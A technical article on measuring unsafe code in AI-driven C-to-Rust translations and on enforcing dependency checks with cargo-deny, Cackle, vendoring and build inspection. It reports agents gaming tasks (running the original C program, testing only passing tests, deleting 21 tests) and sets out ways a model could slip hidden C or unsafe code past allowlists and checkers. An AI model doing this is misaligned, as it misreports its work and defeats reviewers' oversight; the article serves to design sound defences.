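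picoc's zero therefore reflects several changes. The agents rewrote some unsafe code and dropped two functions, and if they followed the user's first message, they also replaced some of their own unsafe code with calls to unsafe code that other people had written. The user applied different standards to wrappers from the agents and wrappers from a published crate. There is a case for doing so, because `nix` has many users who might notice a fault. The researchers also warn that when agents write unsafe Rust, they may introduce subtle memory errors that automatic checks miss. But a reader who sees only the zero can't tell how much of the work moved into other crates.

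An experiment on mujs shows that the zero still has some value. The researchers put 20 known vulnerabilities back into the C source, translated the result, ran the original attack for each one and inspected the code. The translation eliminated 14 of the vulnerabilities, and in four others a crash or other failure replaced the memory corruption. The remaining two let an attacker exhaust the program's stack, which safe Rust doesn't prevent. The model may have seen the published fixes during training, so translation to Rust may not explain all of the improvement. But the attacks targeted the interpreter's own code, where Reboot enforces its rule.

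### IDEAS and the C that remains

Intel's translator, IDEAS, keeps untranslated C in a separate crate where reviewers can see it. According to the tool's documentation, *IDEAS*, it creates three crates for each program or library. For the invented `logpack`, they would look like this:

```text
logpack/          wrappers that C code can call; may use unsafe
logpack-rs/       the translation; forbids unsafe code in every module
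logpack-sys/
  build.rs        builds the mixture of C and Rust
  src/lib.c       C code that IDEAS hasn't translated yet
```

IDEAS adds each translated function or data structure to `logpack-rs`, starting with those that don't depend on others. For a library, it then replaces the C function with a wrapper that has the same C signature. Once the new code compiles and passes any available tests, IDEAS removes the corresponding C from `lib.c`. When the translation is complete, the developer can delete `lib.c`.

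The size of `lib.c` is a better sign of progress than the amount of unsafe code in the translation. Suppose `logpack` began with 4,000 lines of C:

| Stage | Lines left in `lib.c` | Unsafe blocks in `logpack-rs` |
|---|---:|---:|
| First function translated | 3,980 | 0 |
| Half the code translated | 2,000 | 0 |
| All the code translated | 0 | 0 |

`logpack-rs` has no unsafe blocks at any stage of the translation because the compiler would reject them. A score based on that crate alone would be perfect after the first function was translated, even though nearly all of the program was still in C.

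A translator could hide its remaining C using almost the same files. It could give `logpack-sys` a name such as `archive-utils`, add a safe wrapper, and make the safe crate depend on the renamed crate. The safe crate would then have to call the C. With IDEAS, it has no need to, because IDEAS translates a function only after the functions it uses, so the remaining C calls the new Rust. A dependency from `logpack-rs` on a crate that compiles C would therefore be a warning sign, even if neither crate had a suspicious name.

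IDEAS also gives the language model little opportunity to add such a dependency. Arvinte and Cornelius explain that ordinary software chooses the next piece of C, prepares the model's instructions and decides where to put the answer. The model supplies Rust code but can't run programs, whereas Reboot's translating agent can edit files and run commands. IDEAS generates each wrapper's signature with bindgen, asks the model to write only the body, and rejects the answer if any character of the signature has changed. This protects compatibility with C, but the body could still leave the safe translation unused, as the TRACTOR team's wrapper did.

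The line that IDEAS adds to each module checks only the translated code, but Arvinte and Cornelius's own condition for memory safety also covers dependencies. Neither they nor the documentation specifies which third-party crates a translation may use, or whether anyone checks those crates for unsafe code or C.

The Intel researchers' translation of libgit2 shows that leaving functions unfinished can also help a translation reach zero unsafe code. They deliberately left out the existing tests, so the model had only the compiler's messages to guide it. Besides the faulty comparison that made `git blame` crash, the model left several file-system functions as stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the job. Stubs contain no unsafe code, so the missing work didn't add to the unsafe count. A developer and a coding agent later filled in the functions they needed. The repair took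 about eight hours of the developer's time and cost $6.50 in model fees. The translation itself had cost roughly $2,500, based on the reported average of 55 cents for each of about 4,600 pieces. Arvinte and Cornelius don't say whether the added file-system code relies on other crates.

Tests make stubs easier to detect. On the 80 projects in TRACTOR's second battery, GPT-5.4 produced 63 translations that passed all their tests when IDEAS gave it no test results, and 70 when it did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number rose from 73 to 75. But the tests check only behavior, so a call to a C library that did the same job would pass as well as a real translation. When a project has no tests of its own, IDEAS creates placeholder tests that always pass.

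### Safe interfaces, rewards and text searches

Some benchmarks specify the interface that a translation must have. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry et al., 2025) pairs each of 100 C projects with a handwritten safe Rust interface and a set of tests. A translator must implement the interface and pass the tests, so it can't simply keep C's raw pointers in every function signature. But a function with a safe signature can still contain unsafe code, as `first_byte` did, or call a C library. The implementation and the crates it calls therefore need a separate check.

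The choice of measure matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly tries a task and training favors the attempts that earn the highest reward. The rule-guided translator described earlier has a reward based partly on tests, and a wrapper around the original C would score the same on that part as a faithful translation.

Adding a penalty for unsafe code doesn't necessarily help. Let *p* be the share of tests passed and *u* the share of unsafe lines in the translator's own crates. An invented reward might be:

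*R* = *p* − 2*u*

A translation that rewrites the C in Rust, passes 95 per cent of its tests and has 4 per cent unsafe lines gets a reward of 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87. A safe wrapper that calls the original C in another crate passes all the tests and has no unsafe lines in the crates that *u* covers, so it gets 1, the highest possible reward. Doubling the penalty would lower the translation's reward to 0.79 and leave the wrapper's at 1. The penalty can work only if *u* covers the crate that holds the wrapper, and even then the C needs a separate measure.

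Comparisons between finished projects can also mislead when their unsafe counts cover different kinds of code. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, moved from the language Zig to Rust in 2026. A text search that left out the C and C++ libraries stored with the project found 13,365 unsafe blocks. The same search of the main source code of Deno, a similar program written in Rust, would miss the unsafe blocks in the Rust code that calls V8, Google's C++ JavaScript engine, because Deno's developers keep that code in a separate crate. A project that kept the same kind of code in its main source folder would have a higher count without being any less safe. A fair comparison would include the Rust code that calls the JavaScript engine for both programs or exclude it for both, and would describe the C++ engines separately.

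### Documented shortcuts

The closest documented case to a translator hiding C in a dependency comes from Reboot. To find out whether removing features first was useful, the researchers also asked the system to translate each interpreter in one step. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* reports that on pocketpy, the largest program, the translating agent at first wrote a program that simply ran the original C version. In outline, such a program needs only this:

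```rust
use std::process::Command;

fn main() {
    let status = Command::new("./pocketpy-original")
        .args(std::env::args().skip(1))
        .status()
        .expect("could not start the interpreter");
    std::process::exit(status.code().unwrap_or(1));
}
```

This invented example has no unsafe block and no dependencies. It would pass `forbid(unsafe_code)`, and a scan of its dependency graph would find no C, because the C is in a separate program. It would also pass any test run on a machine that has the original program.

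Reboot's other agents caught the shortcut, and the researchers recorded no user interventions in that attempt. The manager agent then started a proper translation but gave up when 11 of 83 tests passed. For a second attempt, the researchers removed the manager's option to give up. This time the manager told the testing and reviewing agents to check only the tests that already passed. The software that enforced the order of the steps accepted its messages, although nobody was checking the failing tests. A fresh manager that repeated the process as a safeguard did the same. The final program passed 50 of the 83 tests.

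A separate test on a machine without the original C program would expose the simplest form of this shortcut. TRACTOR's evaluators already use Falco, a security tool that monitors running programs, to record file changes. Falco can also report when a program starts another one. Neither method would detect C compiled into a dependency, because that code becomes part of the translated program.

The log of Reboot's 29 user interventions includes other attempts to avoid work, such as a testing agent that deleted 21 tests, but no case of an agent hiding the original C in a dependency. The agents that took these shortcuts were trying to finish a task, and the researchers hadn't trained them with a reward for low unsafe counts. A model trained with that reward might behave differently.

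| System | What counts as unsafe | Crates covered | Third-party crates | C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACTOR benchmark | Operations that need unsafe code, as reported by a modified compiler | Translated code; dependencies not stated | Allowed in place of C library functions; no general rule stated | Calls to the C standard library allowed; other C not stated |
| Reboot | Unsafe blocks found by a reviewing agent | Translated code; dependencies not stated | Recommended by the user for picoc; general rule not stated | Running the original program counted as cheating; C in dependencies not stated |
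| IDEAS | Anything that `forbid(unsafe_code)` rejects | The crate that holds the safe translation | Not stated | Kept in a separate crate until translated; C in other dependencies not stated |

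## What can a dependency allowlist enforce?

TRACTOR, Reboot and IDEAS give no general rule on which third-party crates a translation may use. An allowlist is the most direct way to set one. The checker (the person or program that decides whether to accept a translation) tests every package in the dependency graph against a list or a set of conditions, and rejects the translation if any package fails.

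### Three strengths of rule

Under the strictest rule, a translation may use only the standard library. The model can't move unsafe code into a downloaded crate, and reviewers have no third-party code to read. But the model has to write whatever the standard library lacks, such as compression, regular expressions and JSON parsing, which introduces new mistakes. A few jobs can't be done in safe code under this rule. The standard library has no `fork`, for instance, so a full translation of picoc would need its own unsafe code. The rule alone also doesn't keep C out. The translation's build script could run a C compiler, or its Rust code could start the original program, as Reboot's agent did with pocketpy.

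A fixed list of crates restricts the model to packages that somebody has already chosen, so it can't invent a package or pick an obscure one. *Rust Supply Chain Security* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes two malicious crates, `finch-rust` and `sha-rust`, that appeared on crates.io on 5 December 2025 and were downloaded 181 times in total before they were deleted the same day. Until then, a rule that permitted anything on crates.io would have accepted both, while a fixed list would have excluded them. However, someone has to maintain the list, and a model that needs an unlisted crate must write the code itself or fail. Popularity is also a poor reason to list a crate, since Momeu and Sen found faults in all 16 widely used crates they examined.

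The loosest rule accepts any crate that meets stated conditions, such as having no unsafe code, no build script and no known vulnerability. It gives the model the most freedom, and nobody has to keep a list of names. Its value depends on how well the checker can test the conditions, and two obvious tests are weak:

- **The crate forbids unsafe code.** Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively*, point out that the web framework `axum` does this, although the HTTP library `hyper` underneath it contains unsafe code, as do some of hyper's own dependencies. The condition would have to apply to every crate in the graph.
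- **Miri finds no undefined behavior.** Miri can't run C. Momeu and Sen needed another tool, BorrowSanitizer, to confirm 13 violations of Rust's rules on overlapping references, in six crates that execute C.

A model could also publish a new crate designed to meet the conditions. Requiring a minimum age, many downloads or an independent review would make this harder, but would exclude some good small crates.

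### How cargo-deny reads a project

The Cargo plugin cargo-deny, from Embark Studios, can enforce a fixed list and some conditions. It works on the resolved dependency graph, which contains the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency and the features that Cargo has enabled. Build scripts and procedural macros have full access to the computer that runs them, as purplesyringa notes in *no one owes you supply chain security*. cargo-deny doesn't compile anything, so it can reject a package before any of its code runs.

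Embark Studios' *cargo-deny* describes four checks:

- `bans` compares crate names, versions and features with the project's rules, and can look for build scripts and bundled executables.
- `sources` examines where each crate came from, such as crates.io or a Git repository.
- `advisories` looks up each crate in RustSec, a database of known problems in Rust packages. A vulnerability or an unsound interface causes an error, and so, by default, does a notice that nobody maintains the crate any more.
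- `licenses` compares each crate's licence with a list of acceptable ones. This has no bearing on memory safety. It can also miss the licence of a C library if the package that links the library doesn't declare it.

cargo-deny adds up a number for each check that fails (1 for advisories, 2 for bans, 4 for licences and 8 for sources) and returns the total as its exit code. An acceptance script that receives 10 therefore knows that bans and sources both failed. The default settings are lenient, however. A crate from an unknown Git repository produces only a warning, and the check still passes.

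The `bans` check in cargo-deny can use a list of forbidden crates or a list of permitted ones. A `deny` list permits every crate that isn't on it, so a model can use one that nobody thought to forbid. Once the `allow` list has an entry, cargo-deny rejects every crate that isn't on that list. Both lists apply to crate names anywhere in the dependency graph, including indirect dependencies.

A `deny` entry can also name exceptions, called wrappers:

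```toml
deny = [{ crate = "libc", wrappers = ["nix"] }]
```

This allows only `nix` to depend directly on `libc`. In a translation like picoc, it would stop the model from adding `libc` as a direct dependency. The rule covers only direct dependencies between packages, so if `nix` re-exported functions from `libc`, the translation could still call them through `nix`.

A project can also forbid certain features of a crate, permit only certain features, or require an exact set. A list of permitted features is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a later version of the crate may compile C through a feature with a new name. cargo-deny checks the final set of features that Cargo enables, so it also detects features that another dependency requested.

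### A policy for one translation

Suppose the checker lets `logpack` use the invented crates `squeeze`, `fastbits` and `table`. None of them has a build script. `squeeze` has an optional feature, `c-backend`, that hands compression to a C library through another package. A short policy might be:

```toml
[graph]
all-features = true

[bans]
allow = [
    "logpack",
    "squeeze@1.4.0",
    "fastbits@0.9.2",
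    "table@2.0.0",
]

[[bans.features]]
crate = "squeeze"
deny = ["c-backend"]

[bans.build]
allow-build-scripts = []
executables = "deny"
interpreted = "deny"

[sources]
unknown-registry = "deny"
unknown-git = "deny"

[advisories]
yanked = "deny"
```

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `all-features` | Includes any dependency that `logpack` makes optional |
| `allow` | Rejects every package except these four; the three dependencies must have exactly these versions |
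| `bans.features` | Rejects the graph if any package turns on `c-backend` in `squeeze` |
| `allow-build-scripts` | Rejects any package that has a build script, because the list is empty |
| `executables` | Rejects native programs in packages that run code during the build |
| `interpreted` | Does the same for scripts, such as shell scripts |
| `unknown-registry` | Rejects packages from any registry except crates.io, the default |
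| `unknown-git` | Rejects packages from Git repositories |
| `yanked` | Rejects versions that their publishers have withdrawn |

`logpack` has to be on its own allowlist. Embark Studios' *The [bans] section* describes a newer setting, `allow-workspace = true`, that would automatically permit `logpack` and every other package in the workspace. That is convenient for a company that trusts its own code, but a model that can add packages to the workspace could then add anything.

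The model's first submission turns on the C backend:

```text
logpack 0.1.0
├── squeeze 1.4.0            c-backend enabled
│   ├── fastbits 0.9.2
│   └── squeeze-sys 0.3.0    has a build script
└── table 2.0.0
```

cargo-deny rejects `squeeze-sys` because it isn't on the list and because it has a build script. It also reports the forbidden feature of `squeeze`. All three errors belong to the `bans` check, so the exit code is 2.

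The model then turns off `c-backend`, and `squeeze-sys` disappears from the graph. But the model still wants to use its own 400 lines of unsafe compression code. It copies the source of `table` into a folder, adds the 400 lines, keeps the package's name and version, and puts this in `Cargo.toml`:

```toml
[patch.crates-io]
table = { path = "table" }
```

Cargo now uses the local copy wherever a package asks for `table`. The graph looks the same as one the checker would want to accept:

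```text
logpack 0.1.0
├── squeeze 1.4.0
│   └── fastbits 0.9.2
└── table 2.0.0              local copy with 400 new unsafe lines
```

Every name and version is on the list, and no package has a build script. The `sources` check also passes, because it restricts registries and Git repositories but not local folders. Embark Studios suggests forbidding all registries and Git repositories to make a project use only local copies. cargo-deny accepts the translation and returns 0.

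### A separate rule for local packages

The checker can find the altered `table` in `Cargo.lock` because local packages, unlike downloaded ones, have no `source` line there. A simple rule would reject any local package except `logpack` itself, but it would also rule out designs with several crates, such as that of IDEAS.

A more flexible rule treats every local package, whatever its name, as the translator's own code. The checker permits any number of local packages but compiles them all with `-F unsafe_code`. Cargo's lint cap doesn't apply to local packages, so the compiler would reject the 400 lines in `table`. The ban on build scripts would stop the model from compiling C there instead. A translated library would need an exception for the crate that contains its C wrappers.

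cargo-deny's `wildcards` rule looks as though it might help, since it can report a local dependency with no version number. But the model can satisfy it by adding a version number beside the path.

### What names and versions leave out

A policy based on names doesn't check what a package does. If version 1.4.1 of `squeeze` replaced some Rust with a call to C, a rule that allowed version 1.4.0 or later would accept it, as long as the update had no build script and added no packages. The policy above would reject it because it names an exact version. It would also reject an update that only fixed a security flaw, so somebody has to review updates promptly.

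Banning every build script is harder on ordinary crates than it sounds. `quote`, a library that helps procedural macros generate Rust code, had a build script that ran another program when Lattimore examined it in 2023. A policy that permits such crates can list them under `allow-build-scripts` and have cargo-deny search their files. The relevant settings are:

- `script-extensions` reports files with particular endings. The value `["c", "cpp", "S"]` would make cargo-deny report bundled C, C++ and assembly source.
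- `include-archives` adds compiled code that still needs linking, such as `.a` and `.o` files.
- `include-dependencies` extends the search to the dependencies of a package that runs code during the build. This matters for OpenSSL, whose C files are in a package of their own.
- `include-workspace` adds the project's own packages, which cargo-deny otherwise skips.

If a reviewer has approved a build script, the policy can record the SHA-256 hash of its contents. cargo-deny then skips searching that package while the hash matches, unless Cargo has enabled a feature that the policy lists as requiring a search.

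Even well-known crates can include precompiled files. Tor Project's *cargo-acl / cackle for 3rd party transient deps* reports that `serde`, a widely used library for converting data, once began using binary files that the writer couldn't reproduce, and it credits Cackle, a tool described below, with catching them. cargo-deny can also look for bundled executables, but only in packages with a build script or a procedural macro. A crate that uses a `#[link]` attribute to link a library already on the machine needs neither a build script nor a procedural macro, and it has no C files to find.

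Embark Studios warns that these settings don't protect against deliberately malicious code. A package can compress an executable so that cargo-deny doesn't recognize it. A build script can also use `include!` to insert code from a second file, and a later version can change that file without changing the script's hash. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EmbarkStudios/cargo-deny issues and pull requests* lists an open report from 2025 of a fault in the settings, where allowing a package's build script also allows its executables. According to another report, the table of approved scripts should be headed `[[bans.build.bypass]]`, but the documentation gives a different heading. Testing the settings on a package that ought to fail would show whether they block it before anyone relies on them.

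The choice of platforms can also create a gap. By default, cargo-deny examines the dependencies for every platform, including those the project will never run on. That can make the list much longer, so developers often name their platforms under `targets`. Suppose the policy names only Linux and the submission contains this:

```toml
[target.'cfg(windows)'.dependencies]
squeeze-sys = "0.3"
```

cargo-deny ignores `squeeze-sys`, and the translation passes. This is reasonable if nobody will build `logpack` for Windows. If somebody does, the Windows version contains C that the checker never examined. The `exclude` setting is riskier still, because it removes a package from the graph together with any dependencies that only that package uses. Excluding `squeeze` would hide `fastbits` too.

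### Who controls the policy

By default, cargo-deny reads `deny.toml` from the folder in which it runs. If that folder is the translated project, the model may be able to add a crate to the list or change `deny` to `warn`. The checker should therefore keep the policy where the model can't write, and name it in the command:

```text
cargo deny --locked check --config /checker/deny.toml bans sources advisories
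```

Leaving licence checks out of this command also means that a project's `deny.exceptions.toml` can't affect the result. cargo-deny looks for this file in the project, and the file can permit extra licences for particular crates even when the main policy is stored elsewhere.

The lock file needs the same protection. The `--locked` option stops cargo-deny if `Cargo.lock` is missing or if Cargo would have to change it. This ensures the file fits the manifest, but the build must also use the same file, or the checker could approve one version of `squeeze` and compile another. It is safer for the checker to create the lock file from the submitted manifests in a clean folder, run cargo-deny on the result, and then build with that file and `--locked`.

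The checker should also delete any Cargo configuration file from the submission and supply its own. Cargo's reference for these files, which Rustmax reproduces, lists `[patch]` among the tables they may contain, so the model could replace `table` through `.cargo/config.toml` without changing `Cargo.toml`.

Finally, the checker has to control cargo-deny itself. The command `cargo deny` makes Cargo look for a program called `cargo-deny` and run it, so a model with access to the same machine could substitute a script with that name that always reports success. The checker should install a pinned version in a separate environment. Pinning also protects the policy from changes to the settings, which Embark Studios has made over time. For example, cargo-deny no longer lets a policy reduce an unsoundness advisory to a warning for all crates at once.

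### Permissions for each crate

Some tools restrict what the code in a crate may do, as well as which crates may appear. Lattimore (2023), in *Making Rust supply chain attacks harder with Cackle*, presents Cackle, which gives each crate permission to use unsafe code or particular groups of functions, such as those for files, networks and starting other programs. A policy for `logpack` could include:

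```toml
[pkg.fastbits]
allow_unsafe = true

[pkg.logpack]
allow_apis = ["fs"]
```

The allowlist permits `fastbits` to contain unsafe code and `logpack` to read and write files. `table` has no entry, so it may do neither, and Cackle would report the 400 unsafe lines that the model added to the local copy. Rust users requested a similar rule for Cargo in 2017.

Cackle runs an ordinary Cargo build but wraps the compiler, linker and build scripts in its own programs. It examines the compiled code to find references between functions, then uses debugging information to trace each reference to a package. It ignores functions that the finished program can't reach. If `logpack` used an image library only to compress pictures in memory, the library's unused functions for writing files wouldn't need permission. If an update made `logpack` reach one of those functions, Cackle would report it.

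Cackle is stricter about unsafe code and searches the source for it. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that the word `unsafe` anywhere in a crate's source counts, even if a macro discards it. Cackle would therefore report the earlier crate `rawtools`, whose macro `peek!` was missed by both the lint and cargo-geiger.

Cackle also gives some warning that a dependency uses C. It won't run a build script that calls `gcc` until someone has given the script permission to start other programs. It also reports any script that passes extra linker arguments to Cargo, because the linker might add code that Cackle can't check. Once someone approves the request, however, Cackle doesn't limit what the C library can do. It doesn't limit approved unsafe Rust either, so the model could still hide its 400 lines in a local copy of `fastbits`.

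Cackle's *cargo-acl 0.9.0* advises users to assume that a determined person can get around the tool. For example, a procedural macro could detect that Cackle is running and generate different code. Cackle works only on Linux, so it misses code that a crate compiles only on Windows or a Mac. The evidence on how it performs is informal. Lattimore ran it on a few popular programs and found that usually a bit under half of their crates needed no special permission. Among the rest, the most common permission by far was for unsafe code, and he couldn't see why a number of crates needed it.

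### Cargo Scan

Zoghbi and colleagues have tested a related tool, Cargo Scan, more thoroughly. It reads Rust source and marks what they call effects, which include unsafe operations, declarations of C functions, file and network access, and the creation of closures (small functions that a program can pass around as values). A reviewer then labels each effect as safe, unsafe or dependent on the caller. If a function reads whatever file its caller names, the reviewer would label that read as dependent on the caller, and Cargo Scan would then show the reviewer every call to the function.

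In October 2025 the researchers ran the tool on the 10,000 most downloaded crates and found no effects in 3,434 of them. Roughly 3 per cent of the crates contained about 85 per cent of all effects. Zoghbi and colleagues conclude that people can declare the 3,434 crates safe without reading them, which would make "no effects" an attractive condition for an allowlist.

For memory safety, that condition is too strict because it disqualifies crates that read a file or create a closure, even if they contain no unsafe code. It is also too loose. The researchers examined each crate separately, so a crate with no effects of its own could still call one that contains unsafe code or C. A checker would have to apply the condition to the whole dependency graph, and fewer than 3,434 crates would then pass.

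For crates with effects, Cargo Scan mainly reduces how much code a person has to read. Zoghbi and colleagues reviewed `hyper` and its dependencies with all optional features enabled, a total of 30 packages and about 160,000 lines. They had to read a median of 0.4 per cent of each package's lines, although their abstract gives 0.2 per cent. The mean was 13.1 per cent because a few packages required much more reading. In `bytes`, a library for handling blocks of data, they read 1,425 lines, almost as many as in `hyper` itself.

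The researchers report that in over a year of commercial use, Cargo Scan cut the review of a new crate from several days to a few hours, though they give no measurements. A reviewer still has to decide whether each effect is safe, so the tool can replace a person in an acceptance check only for crates without effects. It also doesn't analyze what build scripts do or any code they generate, which the researchers leave for future work.

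## What do vendoring and build inspection reveal?

Cargo Scan doesn't examine what build scripts do, and cargo-deny doesn't compile anything, so neither can tell you whether a finished program contains C. To find out, you have to look at the dependencies' files, watch the build, and examine the executable.

### What cargo vendor copies

`cargo vendor` copies the source of every crates.io and Git dependency into a folder, normally called `vendor`. According to the command's source code, Rust's *vendor.rs*, Cargo unpacks each crates.io package whole, except for a few housekeeping files such as Git's settings. The folder can therefore contain C files that the project never compiles. The command also can't filter packages by platform, so a project that runs only on Linux still gets the packages it would need on Windows.

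Cargo doesn't copy local packages into `vendor`, because they are already in the project. A reviewer who searched only `vendor` would miss the altered copy of `table` from the allowlist example, which the model had put in a separate folder.

Copying the files doesn't make Cargo use them. For that, the project needs a few lines of configuration, which `cargo vendor` prints when it finishes:

```toml
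# .cargo/config.toml
[source.crates-io]
replace-with = "vendored-sources"

[source.vendored-sources]
directory = "vendor"
```

With this setup, called source replacement, Cargo takes any crates.io package listed in a manifest from `vendor`. Rust's *Source Replacement* explains that Cargo assumes the code in both places is identical. Developers who want to change a dependency are supposed to use `[patch]` instead.

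### Altered copies

Cargo does little to test that assumption. Each vendored package has a `.cargo-checksum.json` file with a SHA-256 hash of every other file in the package and a hash of the original archive from crates.io. Before Cargo compiles the package, it hashes the listed files again and stops if one has changed. This catches accidental edits to vendored files, but Cargo's comment in each checksum file warns that it is "not a security mechanism".

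Suppose the model puts its 400 lines of unsafe compression code into `vendor/table/src/lib.rs` and updates that file's hash in the checksum file. According to the Rust source code for this check, Cargo reads the archive's hash from the checksum file without recalculating it, so the old value still matches `Cargo.lock` and the build succeeds. The lock file still lists crates.io as the source of `table`, so a search for local packages finds nothing. Cargo also keeps its lint cap on the package, so `-F unsafe_code` doesn't stop the build.

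The model could also add a file without changing any hash, because Cargo checks only the files on the list. If a package's manifest has no `build` setting, Cargo runs any `build.rs` it finds in the package's root directory. A new `build.rs` in such a package should therefore run without causing a checksum error. The line `build = false`, which `flate2` has in its manifest, prevents this.

The checker can find both changes by making a new copy and comparing the two:

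```text
cargo vendor --locked /checker/fresh
diff -r vendor /checker/fresh
```

By default, `cargo vendor` ignores any source replacement in the project's configuration, so the new copy comes from crates.io. The destination should be empty because with the `--versioned-dirs` option, which adds a version number to every folder name, Cargo keeps any crates.io package already there, even if it has been altered. The simplest policy is to discard the model's `vendor` folder and build from the new one.

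A perfect match with the registry shows only that the vendored copy is faithful. On 20 August 2026 someone published a malicious version of `arrayref`, a popular crate, probably after breaking into its author's computer or account. Goregaokar (2026), in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, reports that crates.io deleted it after 86 minutes. Projects that had vendored an earlier version were unaffected, but any project that vendored the malicious one during those 86 minutes would still have it, and at the time its copy would have matched the registry exactly. Vendoring keeps the code from changing and lets people read it, but somebody still has to judge whether it is safe.

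### Locked, offline and frozen

Three Cargo options help to ensure that the build uses the code that the checker examined. Rust's *cargo-vendor(1)* defines them as follows:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--locked` | Cargo stops if `Cargo.lock` is missing or if Cargo would have to change it |
| `--offline` | Cargo doesn't use the network |
| `--frozen` | Both of the above |

`--offline` on its own can make Cargo pick an older version of a package than it would online, because Cargo then chooses only from packages already on the machine. `--frozen` avoids this because the lock file determines the versions. Once a project has vendored all its dependencies, `cargo build --frozen` should work without downloading anything.

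The options restrict Cargo but not the programs it starts. The malicious `arrayref` depended on a new crate called `proc-macro1`, whose build script downloaded another program. `--offline` wouldn't have stopped the download, but building on a machine with no network connection would have.

### Searching the files for native code

With the source in one place, a search for C, C++, assembly and compiled files takes one command:

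```text
find . -type f \( -iname '*.c' -o -iname '*.cc' -o -iname '*.cpp' \
  -o -iname '*.s' -o -iname '*.asm' -o -iname '*.o' -o -iname '*.obj' \
  -o -iname '*.a' -o -iname '*.lib' -o -iname '*.so' \
  -o -iname '*.dll' -o -iname '*.dylib' \)
```

The checker should run the search in the project's main folder so that it covers local packages too. cargo-deny can do a similar search through its build settings, but only in some packages. A file's extension is weak evidence of its contents, because a build script can make `gcc` compile a file with any name as C. The Unix program `file` recognizes object files and archives by their contents, but it can't identify one that a package has compressed or encrypted.

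A C file in the vendor folder may not be compiled into the program. The folder for `libz-sys` contains 15 C files even on a machine where its build script links the system's zlib. Other packages include C only for Windows, or as test data for a tool that reads C. One way to check whether a file is needed is to delete it, remove its entry from `.cargo-checksum.json`, and build again from scratch. If the build still succeeds, the program didn't need that file on that machine.

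The search can also miss C code that a program uses, because a build script may link an already installed library or, if it has a network connection, download the source.

### What Cargo reports about a build

To illustrate the remaining checks, suppose version 1.4.1 of `squeeze` replaces some of its Rust with a C file, `pack.c`, containing one function, `pack_block`. The crate's build script follows the earlier `gcc` and `ar` example from Rust's documentation and produces the archive `libpack.a`. The manifest has no `links` key.

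`cargo metadata` describes every package in the dependency graph without compiling any of them. Its output includes the `links` value, which is empty for `squeeze`. It also lists a `custom-build` target, which means that the package has a build script. Many build scripts compile no C, so the presence of one is only a reason to look further. Arch Linux's *CARGO-METADATA(1)* notes that the output covers all platforms by default. The `--filter-platform` option limits the dependency graph to one platform, but each package's entry still lists every dependency that its manifest declares. A checker that reads those lists instead of the graph might flag a Windows package that the Linux program never uses.

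Cargo gives better evidence during the build. With `--message-format=json`, it prints a message for each build script. For `squeeze`, the relevant parts would look like this:

```json
{
  "reason": "build-script-executed",
  "linked_libs": ["static=pack"],
  "linked_paths": ["native=/work/target/debug/build/squeeze-4f1c/out"],
  "out_dir": "/work/target/debug/build/squeeze-4f1c/out"
}
```

The second line shows that Cargo will link a static library called `pack`, which becomes part of the executable. The last two lines contain the same folder. `out_dir` is where Cargo tells a build script to save its files, so the script has either compiled the library or copied it there. A path such as `/usr/lib` would suggest a library installed on the machine. Rust's *custom build.rs* shows that Cargo also distinguishes the two kinds of path, giving the linker those inside the output folder first.

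According to Rust's *External tools*, Cargo prints this message even when it reuses the values it saved last time instead of running the script again. The checker should therefore start with an empty build folder, because Cargo might otherwise repeat saved values that the model had supplied with its submission.

The messages can also omit linked code. A crate can link an installed library through a `#[link]` attribute without a build script, so there is no message. A build script can also use the `cargo::rustc-link-arg` instruction to pass an argument directly to the linker. That argument could name an object file, but the message has no field for it. Cargo applies this instruction only to the script's own package, so the gap matters more for `logpack`'s build script than for `squeeze`'s. The checker can search the script's saved output for the instruction.

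### Building without a C compiler

A more direct test is to build the project on a machine that can't compile C and has no network connection. On Linux, the Rust compiler normally uses `gcc` to link the finished program, so the checker can't just delete it. The checker can instead remove `cc1` and `as`, the separate programs `gcc` uses to compile C and to handle assembly, because `gcc` can still link without them. The machine must also have no other C compiler, such as Clang.

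`squeeze` fails this test. The script in Rust's documentation checks that `gcc` started but not that it succeeded, so the build would stop only when the Rust compiler couldn't find `libpack.a`. `flate2` with its `zlib` feature would also fail, even on a machine with zlib installed, because `libz-sys` compiles a small C program to check whether the system's copy works.

A package can also fail the test without adding C to the program, because some build scripts compile a few lines of C only to learn something about the machine. A package can pass while using C if it finds an installed library through `pkg-config` or includes an archive that its author compiled earlier. It could also use Rust when there is no C compiler and C when there is one. The checker should therefore keep and accept the executable from this build, since a later build on a developer's laptop might contain C.

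To find out which files a project compiles, the checker can replace `gcc` with a small program that records each command and then runs the real compiler. For `squeeze`, the record would include `pack.c`.

### What remains in the finished program

An executable on Linux lists the shared libraries it needs, and `readelf -d` prints this list without running the program. If `logpack` used the system's zlib, the list would include `libz.so.1`. `pack_block` is part of the executable, so `libpack` isn't on the list. The list for an ordinary Rust program usually includes `libc.so.6`, the system's C library, and `libgcc_s.so.1`, which Rust uses to clean up after a panic. A rule that rejected every program with a C library on this list would reject nearly all Rust programs on Linux.

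`nm` prints the symbol table, which records the names of functions. The Rust compiler normally adds details such as the crate to a function's name, while C compilers on Linux leave the name unchanged, so a C function such as `pack_block` would stand out. But so would a Rust function with the `no_mangle` attribute, or the routines that the compiler adds for jobs such as copying memory or dividing large integers.

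Debug information, which lets a debugger connect machine code to source code, also records the language of each source file. Checking it can reveal C, but would miss `pack.c`, because `gcc` adds debug information only if the build script passes the option `-g`, and the script in Rust's documentation doesn't. The `cc` crate passes `-g` in builds that have debug information turned on, so the check works better for packages that use `cc`. The check can also wrongly flag C in the compiler's own runtime code.

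The checker can remove most of the false alarms by building an empty Rust program with the same compiler and settings, then ignoring whatever appears in both programs. It should also override the project's settings for debug information and symbols, because Cargo leaves debug information out of release builds by default and a project can remove the symbol table with `strip = true` in its manifest.

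Another tool, cargo-auditable, stores the names and versions of a program's crates inside the executable. This list takes up under 4 kB, even with more than 400 dependencies, according to docs.rs' *cargo-auditable*. If someone later finds a vulnerability in `squeeze` 1.4.1, a company can scan its installed programs to find the ones affected. Several Linux distributions, including Alpine and NixOS, build their Rust packages this way. However, the tool doesn't record the versions of C libraries. Its developers also warn against relying on such lists against supply-chain attacks, because a malicious library can remove itself from the list.

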